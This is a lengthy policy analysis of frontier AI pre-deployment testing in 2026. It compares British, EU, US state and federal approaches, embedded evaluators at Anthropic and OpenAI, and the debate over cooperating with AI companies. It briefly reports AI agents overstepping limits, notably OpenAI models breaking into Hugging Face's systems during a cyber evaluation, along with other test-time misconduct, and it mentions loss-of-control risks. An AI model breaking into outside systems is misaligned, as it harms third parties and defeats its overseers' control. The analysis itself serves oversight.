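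There is a serious case that the arrangement worked. It recovered within six weeks, without a lawsuit or a new law, because all sides had something to gain from it. The companies get their safeguards probed by experienced attackers, Britain gets early warning of dangerous abilities, and the US government gets a partner that can run tests its own institute may lack the staff for. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that the British institute had more overall capacity than the American one, The Next Web reported.

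Cooperation also continued in other forms. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, the institute published its unfavourable finding about Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Neither government had to admit to breaking an agreement, which probably made it easier for the White House to back down. A formal contract dispute could easily have lasted longer than six weeks.

The institute regained access too late to influence the launch of Mythos 5.1, though a test in October might still have found flaws for Anthropic to repair. The six weeks it lost were also a long time at the current pace of releases, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. And it is doubtful how much the White House values British testing, given how readily it asked companies to withhold their models.

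Some critics had expected the loss to last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that it was "unserious" to base British AI strategy on the UK government's institute beyond the next two years. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Britain regained access a month later, which counts against his first prediction. His warning about relying on the institute beyond two years is harder to dismiss, because the American interest he described has not changed.

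*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British officials' fear that reviewing frontier models would become "the sole province of Washington". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it did not regulate online speech as it does. Byrne does not speak for the US government, but his comment points to a weakness of voluntary access, which is that an American administration can make it part of a bargain over something unrelated to the safety of the models.

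### Access to the November models

In September The Next Web proposed judging the arrangement by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. Opus 5.5 came out while the American request was still in force, so the models released in November are a fairer test. By then the companies had reportedly been free to share models with Britain for about four weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

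By the standard applied to earlier releases, it is still unclear whether Britain got access to any of the three. The October reports establish only that the White House would allow the companies to share models. A company with permission may still decide not to share a model, or may share it too late for a useful test. Narayan said he was "very confident" of access but did not name a particular model. Official silence would not show that the institute had been left without access, because the Cabinet Office disclosed the test of Astra in response to questions about a different company's model.

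## What could replace voluntary access

Britain regained early access in October 2026 because the White House changed its mind, and could lose it again for the same reason. Access that neither a company nor a government can withdraw at will would have to come from legislation, or from contracts that bring private evaluators into the companies. By December 2026 the European Union could legally demand a model for testing, but no law in Britain or the United States obliged a company to let the government test a model before release.

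### A testing law in Britain

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its ministers have since defended voluntary testing. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He added that the institute already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test, which weakened this defence of voluntary testing. The science minister has also suggested that Britain could keep relying on voluntary testing, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*.

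The government does not appear to have introduced a bill by early December, so the terms are still undecided. The obvious design would let the institute demand access to any frontier model before a company offers it to British customers. A company that refused could face a fine based on its turnover, or a ban on sales until it complied. Parliament would also have to decide whether a bad test result could delay a launch and who could order the delay, since the government has always said the institute is not a regulator.

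The law would have to define what companies must hand over. eWEEK points out that a test could cover the underlying model alone, or the model working as an agent with software tools, passwords and internet access. The agents that misbehaved in the institute's July tests had internet access, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed their misbehavior.

A law covering products sold in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. But the same underlying model was on general sale as Fable 5.1, so a law covering underlying models would have applied to it.

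Even a well-drafted law would depend on companies wanting British customers. A company could launch in the United States before Britain, leaving the institute to test a model already in use elsewhere. Parliament also could not overrule an American export order. A legal duty to the institute, or a binding contract, would however have given companies a reason to refuse the White House's request in September.

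### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the strongest testing power now in force. Hurel and colleagues explain that the Act regulates AI models separately from the products built on them. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, try to break the safeguards, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

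The European Commission's AI Office can also test such a model itself, to check that the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a software connection or ask for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. If the risk is serious, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

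The Act's weak point is timing. It does not require the AI Office to test a model before it goes on sale, so officials are most likely to use the power on a model that Europeans are already using. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by about the time of its launch. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and can show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

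The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. An unused power can still influence companies, but only if they believe officials would use it. The US government opposes much foreign regulation of American AI companies, and the Commission would have to weigh a fine against the risk of a trade dispute.

### California and New York

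Neither state requires government testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

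A company can satisfy that last rule by writing that no outsider took part. The rule is close to what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but a Californian developer now has to say by launch day whether outsiders took part, and the state can penalise a false answer. If the law had applied to Google when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have been harder for the company to put off questions about outside testers for weeks.

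The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers. The law doesn't let officials examine a model or stop its release. The threshold is another weakness, because a developer that learns to build strong models with less computing power could fall below it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian model and likewise leaves testing to the companies. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, creates a new state office to oversee developers, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

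Congress could override both laws. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wants existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as rigorous as the company's proposal.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the toughest bill in Congress in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and a company that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill. Like Obernolte's bill to establish the US institute in law, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

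OpenAI and Anthropic also published proposals in early June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compares them in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The main difference it identifies is that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not block a release, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The institute also notes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including qualified assessors and agreed thresholds, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

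Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that President Trump's executive order of 2 June should go further and require testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the government should be able to block or deter deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers. Quartz reported that civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

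Two days after Amodei published this, the government used export law, not a testing regime of this kind, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Amodei's November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. The government could also block risky training. This would let officials act before a model is finished, which no access agreement allows, and would cover models that a company uses only internally.

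The plan is an "early outline" and not a bill, but Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that do not, so voluntary limits tend to be weaker than the limits companies say they would accept in law.

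Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative newsletter, asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford auditors, resident evaluators and a three-month wait, while a new competitor might not be able to. A company that helps to write a testing standard may also write one that its own models already meet.

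But the plan covers only frontier companies, few of which are small, and a waiting period would probably set back the leading company most. The same complaint applies to the approach Sacks prefers. He welcomed the White House Accord of September, under which companies choose their auditors and face no legal penalty, so they have more control over their own supervision than they would under Amodei's plan.

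Sacks sees Anthropic's self-interest as a reason to have fewer rules, but Karpf (2026) sees it as a reason not to let the company write them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf's response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for a slowdown. Congress could address both critics' concerns by adopting Amodei's principles and leaving the thresholds, standards and exemptions to people with no stake in the result.

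### Strengthening the US institute

The US government could improve its testing without making it compulsory. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu made two proposals for the scheme under the June executive order. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model early.

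Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The research centres that would assess the companies already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from those companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

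This would give the government more testers than the US institute can afford and make its findings more credible. But a company could still decline to take part, and officials could still keep the results secret. Congress would have to address both problems. Besides passing Obernolte's bill, lawmakers could give the institute's director a fixed term and require the institute to publish the date and general result of every test. Either measure would have helped during the departures and the publishing halt of 2026.

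### METR at Anthropic

While governments debated, the two leading companies gave private evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

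Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before launch. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and a model that acts against its instructions could already have done damage there. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring, which testers cannot judge from the model alone. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. A test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The same criticism applies to any law that gives a government access only shortly before release.

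According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under the new arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

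METR was allowed to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions rested on it. That is more than either government institute has told the public about its own confidentiality terms. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The report nevertheless led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

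Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR began working inside Anthropic, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit those companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not solve the problem. Nobody outside Anthropic can make it continue the arrangement if a report seriously harms the company.

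### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its own is not comparable to an employee's.

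Transluce has also published unusually full terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults. They accept no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on each request for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include at least one of the models it will examine. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

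Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

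METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks more like a contract for services than an outside assessment.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

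*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly agree to such delays, which are acceptable if short. But if a model is about to launch, a delay can mean that customers learn of a problem only after they start using the model.

### How the options compare

The table compares the main options on the five tests. It leaves out the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which will lapse within weeks. The entries for Britain and for Amodei's plan describe what a law could do, because neither government has drafted such a law.

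| Option | Refusal | Access | Consequence | Disclosure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing law (no bill) | Could carry fines or a ban on sales | Could begin before release | Could allow officials to delay a launch | Could require a public record of tests | Until Parliament repeals it; a US export order could still block access |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Deep, but mostly after launch | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Full risk reports go to officials, not the public | Needs new EU legislation to repeal; use depends on the Commission |
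| California law (in force) and New York law (from January 2027) | No government test to refuse | None for government | None | Companies must publish safety information | Congress could override both |
| Amodei's plan (outline) | Would become a legal duty | Outside testers, and evaluators on site during development | Government could block risky training | Not settled | Would need a new act to repeal |
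| METR at Anthropic (since October 2026) | Anthropic can end it | Deep, during development | Anthropic decides | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | As long as Anthropic wants it |
| Assessors at OpenAI (pilots) | OpenAI can refuse requests | Narrow, during training and internal use | OpenAI decides | Reports with redactions; Transluce cannot cover internal-only models | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

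Only the EU has rules in force that let it penalise a company for withholding a model. The embedded evaluators see more, and earlier, but have no power if the company sends them away. A legislature could combine the two by requiring companies to host evaluators and giving a regulator the power to act on what they find. This is close to how bank supervision works and to what Amodei now proposes.

### What compulsory testing could cost

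Delay is the most obvious drawback of compulsory testing. At the pace of Anthropic's September launches, compulsory 30-day tests of successive models would overlap, and a small institute might not manage both. Delay can also harm safety, because better safeguards would also have to wait for testing. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that its outside assessors would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have the staff and facilities. A law could limit the delay by letting a company launch if the testers miss a deadline, and by exempting updates that only strengthen safeguards.

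Compulsory testing could also make leaks more likely. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including stolen passwords and connections that stay open after a test has finished. They recommend giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. Companies can currently refuse testers whose security they do not trust, but a testing law would remove that option. If the UK, the EU and the US each required access to the same model, it would be only as secure as the least secure of the three testers. A law should therefore hold government testers to a security standard and make someone liable if they fail to meet it.

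Political misuse is a more serious worry after the summer of 2026. A government that can block a release may use the power against a company it dislikes, or trade approval for a favour. But the US government has already taken models off the market without a testing law. A statute that set out the procedure and let companies appeal to a court would make such misuse harder than it is now. Misuse would still be possible, particularly if the president could dismiss whoever decides.

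Companies may also respond to a legal duty by doing only what it requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. If a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to make its promises vague.

A law could also weaken testing. Companies have voluntarily given British testers access that a law might not mention, such as to model versions without cyber filters. If Parliament listed what companies must hand over, some would probably provide nothing more, and the list would soon be out of date. The law could instead require whatever access a competent tester reasonably needs, and leave the institute free to agree on more with companies. Companies would dispute what is reasonable, and the model might be off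 the market before a court decided.

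## Whether the record supports working with AI companies

People who fear the consequences of advanced AI disagree about whether to work with the companies building it. Reformists want to make those companies safer by working with them, such as by testing their models and helping them fix faults. Abolitionists want to stop the development of the most powerful systems, and think cooperation mainly helps the companies. Both cite the testing agreements, because officials' three years of dealings with the leading developers include enough successes and failures to support either side.

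### The two positions

The dispute over working with AI companies began before the agreements. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community" who went to the same parties. He wrote in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that AI safety worked like that, since two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

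Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. The first considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible, while the second wants nobody to race to build it. Tegmark writes that the first camp tends to support voluntary commitments, and the second wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts approve them.

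Many people fit neither camp. Someone can think the AI race is reckless and still want government testers to examine every model. A commenter on Tegmark's Effective Altruism Forum post had polled the forum's users. Of the 39 who voted, 13% wanted nobody to ever build human-level AI, 47% wanted a pause now or after some trigger, and 31% wanted other regulation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people hold a range of positions between the two camps.

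The campaign group PauseAI takes a nearly abolitionist position. In June 2025 it held its biggest protest until then outside Google DeepMind's London office, over the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, said the climate movement had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative" (Transformer, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Another group, ControlAI, drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

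AI researchers disagree too. Jones also reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and had written that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, "is acting with responsibility". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he believed the company was "trying its best", but that there was not yet a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions.

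Research institutes that criticise voluntary testing usually want to add legal powers to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in July 2026 that the UK institute had world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulators who could act on its findings. It called for a regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). Two years earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Andrew Strait argued in IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that evaluations were worth the money but needed "comprehensive legislation and robust enforcement" behind them.

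The agreements' defenders include the politicians who made them. Rishi Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions had to do the marking, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "stepped up in a way few would have thought possible". Microsoft defends the agreements on the grounds that the institutes have national security expertise that companies lack.

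### The argument for opposing the companies

Different critics make different parts of the abolitionist argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A government institute sees an unreleased model only if the company consents.
2. Companies withdraw their consent when testing costs them something.
3. In the meantime, cooperation gives them a legitimacy they have not earned.
4. Therefore, working with them does not restrain them.

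Hardly anyone disputes that access depends on consent. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the MP Charlie Maynard telling Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in July 2026 that Britain relied on "the good graces of the Americans". Maynard said the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate, but called Britain's access "very tenuous".

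The best reply is that companies are under pressure to consent, because they want the testers' expertise and good relations with governments that can regulate them or buy their products. Narayan said that Britain had won its access through "capability, not statute", and that he knew of no country outside the United States that had used the law to obtain models before release. Legislation would make Britain less dependent on companies' consent, but a company could still avoid testing by staying out of the British market.

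It is less certain that companies withdraw consent when testing works against their interests. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, but there is no evidence that it did so for that reason. Bad publicity has not ended cooperation. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra weeks after the institute reported misconduct by one of the company's models. Anthropic published its own analysis of Mythos 5's misconduct alongside the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

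But an embarrassing report harms a company much less than a missed launch. There is no public record of either institute asking a company to postpone a launch, so nobody knows whether companies would keep agreeing to testing after such a request. In the nearest case, Anthropic let testers attack Fable 5 before launch but declined to withdraw the model when the White House asked. Abolitionists have a stronger case that companies ignore advice that is expensive to follow than that companies stop letting testers in.

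The legitimacy objection applies while cooperation is going well. Transformer reported a concern that AI companies could use the work of safety advocates to look responsible while they continue to build more powerful models, a practice called "safetywashing". A company can name a government institute in its launch announcement, and many readers will assume the government approved the model. Both institutes have warned against reading their results that way, but far fewer people see those warnings than see the announcement.

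Cooperation can also give the voluntary system legitimacy it doesn't deserve. When Maynard asked the minister, Narayan, about giving the institute legal powers, Narayan answered that Britain already had early access and asked why the mechanism should change. A company that cooperates therefore gives ministers a reason not to legislate, whether or not it means to.

However, a public promise also gives critics a standard to hold a company to. PauseAI based its case against Google on the commitments the company signed in Seoul. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues for holding the company accountable to "maintain the legitimacy" of the international AI summits and help pass future regulation. So even a group that distrusts the companies saw some value in the summits where they made their promises.

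The legitimacy objection applies much more to the US institute than to the British one. The British institute publishes results that embarrass the companies, which it would not do if it existed to flatter them. The US institute has stopped publishing reviews of American models, so a company can truthfully announce that the US government tested its model while the public cannot learn what the testers found.

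On the public record, the abolitionists' conclusion is right if restraint means only stopping or delaying a release, since no institute's finding is known to have done either. But findings have made at least one company repair its safeguards, so the conclusion is wrong if that also counts as restraint.

The argument also doesn't compare cooperation with opposition, and cooperation could be weak but still achieve more. PauseAI's protest and the parliamentarians' letter came a few months before Google named the UK institute at the launch of Gemini 3. If the protest and letter influenced Google, the campaigners succeeded in getting more cooperation. Neither campaigners nor testers have stopped a model, but the US government used export law to stop one for 18 days.

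### The argument for cooperation

Reformists say first that testing has built expertise in government. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Several of these use its free testing software, Inspect. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, The Star reported, so people who could not use the model had an independent account of what it could do.

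Abolitionists can answer that public money built this expertise, not the companies' goodwill. The US institute had agreements with the same companies but still lost staff and leaders. Testers can also learn a great deal from models that anyone can download, but those models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. A government that tested only downloadable models would therefore learn of a new danger only after the companies' customers could already cause it.

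Reformists also point to faults that testers found and companies fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, write that the institute has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release evaluations. This is better evidence for pre-release testing than the 2025 fixes, which neither institute tied to an unreleased model. But it does not show how many vulnerabilities were serious or how many the companies fixed before launch.

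An abolitionist can accept all these repairs and still object that the government is providing quality control for products it should oppose. The two sides disagree about which danger matters most, and the testing record can't settle that. Each repaired safeguard prevents some harm if the main danger is that criminals will misuse today's models. But repairs to a current model matter little if the main danger is that a future one will escape human control, and they may do harm if they help a company move on to the next model sooner.

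The number of companies with American agreements grew from two in 2024 to five in May 2026, which reformists can cite as a sign that cooperation spreads. But the three new companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed just after alarm over Mythos Preview and reports that the White House was considering compulsory tests. They may have signed because they valued the testing, because they expected stricter requirements, or both. If the threat of regulation persuaded them, the people demanding regulation deserve part of the credit.

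### Whether voluntary testing leads to law

Reformists hope that voluntary testing will help bring about legislation. The UK government had this in mind when it founded its institute, and expected the institute's evidence to support "technically grounded international governance". Testing could help lawmakers by training officials, producing methods that a law can refer to, and showing companies that they can tolerate outside scrutiny.

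In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the UK institute's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* and recommended legislation to fill ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The gaps include the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment. The committee also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

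The UK government has no bill devoted to testing, but in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

Other ministers' statements suggest the opposite. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He told the BBC that unilateral British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The clause is technically compatible with his position, since a power to inspect some companies does not require every model to pass a test. His warning is plausible, but avoiding legislation did not protect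 the institute's early access, which it lost in September when Britain had no such law.

Progress has also been slow. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, said the next government "should stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed (Computer Weekly). More than two years later, ministers still disagree in public about whether to make testing compulsory.

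The public failures of voluntary testing seem to have done more to build support for legislation than its successes. In July Narayan could cite the institute's access as an argument against changing the system. By November, after models had attacked real targets and the White House had interrupted British testing, the same MPs who had questioned him, whose committee now had a wider remit, were asking for legal powers. They could make precise recommendations partly because the institute had learned what testers need during three years of voluntary testing.

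### Who caused the lapses of 2026

The companies themselves apparently caused the gaps in testing before 2026, such as those for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has reported that a government told OpenAI or Google to limit testing.

Governments caused most of the problems in 2026. American officials stopped their own institute from publishing reviews of American models, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that President Trump's June order strengthens the state's claim to see a model before anyone else.

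In July, researchers from Oxford warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The next day, the Commons science committee published a report warning that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies" (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)).

Responsibility for Mythos 5.1 is harder to assign. Anthropic most likely withheld it because of what the White House wanted, but another possible reason is that the UK institute had suspended further testing of Anthropic's Mythos model after the July incident, as the newspaper Eastern Eye reported. If the suspension was still in force in late August, the institute may not have been ready for a new version. But its director said it lacked access, not that it had turned the model down, and it was able to test OpenAI's Astra at about the same time.

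The September lapse is therefore weak evidence that companies evade testing to protect their profits, but it does show that Anthropic put its relations with the White House ahead of those with British testers. The gaps of 2024 and 2025 still count against the companies.

The governments contributed to the lapses, which is a problem for both reformists and abolitionists. Reformists rely on public institutes to be the trustworthy partner in these agreements. Abolitionists need governments even more, because only a government can enforce a ban on superintelligence or a licensing system like the one for medicines. Officials would have to test models to know which ones a ban covers, publish their findings and resist political pressure. An administration that silences its testers would be no better at enforcing a ban than at carrying out these agreements.

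The lapses weigh most against arrangements that nobody can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted testing for well over a year, and British ministers wanted it to continue, but a request from one White House office was enough to interrupt it. A written agreement would not prevent this unless it was also binding.

Access returned just as informally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the American request and the report of its withdrawal. Stan reported that Narayan gave some of the credit to a summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. *Just Security*, an American law and policy journal, had warned about this kind of dependence in the spring, after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. Its article said the company's decision was cause for relief, but that a government's reliance on "a company’s goodwill, rather than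 the force of law, should alarm us."

### What evidence would favour each side

Several possible events would strengthen one side's case.

| Observation | Would favour | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company postpones a major launch by weeks because of an institute's finding | Reformists | No known case |
| A company keeps giving a foreign institute early access after its own government asks it to stop | Reformists | No known case |
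| Parliament passes a testing law that draws on the institute's methods | Reformists | A clause on inspection proposed; ministers divided |
| A company withholds its next model after a critical finding, with no government involved | Abolitionists | No confirmed case |
| A company launches a model with a serious fault that an institute had reported, and people come to harm | Abolitionists | No known case |
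| Ministers defeat a testing law by arguing that voluntary access is enough | Abolitionists | Narayan used the argument in July, but there was no bill to defeat |

A delayed release would be persuasive only if it cost the company money and the institute's finding was the cause, since companies postpone products for many other reasons. Postponing a minor update by two days proves little, but holding back a flagship model for a month while a rival launched would lose the company customers and revenue.

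If an institute's findings delayed a launch, the delay would be the best evidence for reformists, who favor working with AI companies, but only if outsiders knew about it. The institutes could report each year, without naming companies, how many launches changed because of their findings and how long any delays lasted. Testing more models would not strengthen the reformists' case, because their critics also expect companies to keep accepting tests that burden them little.
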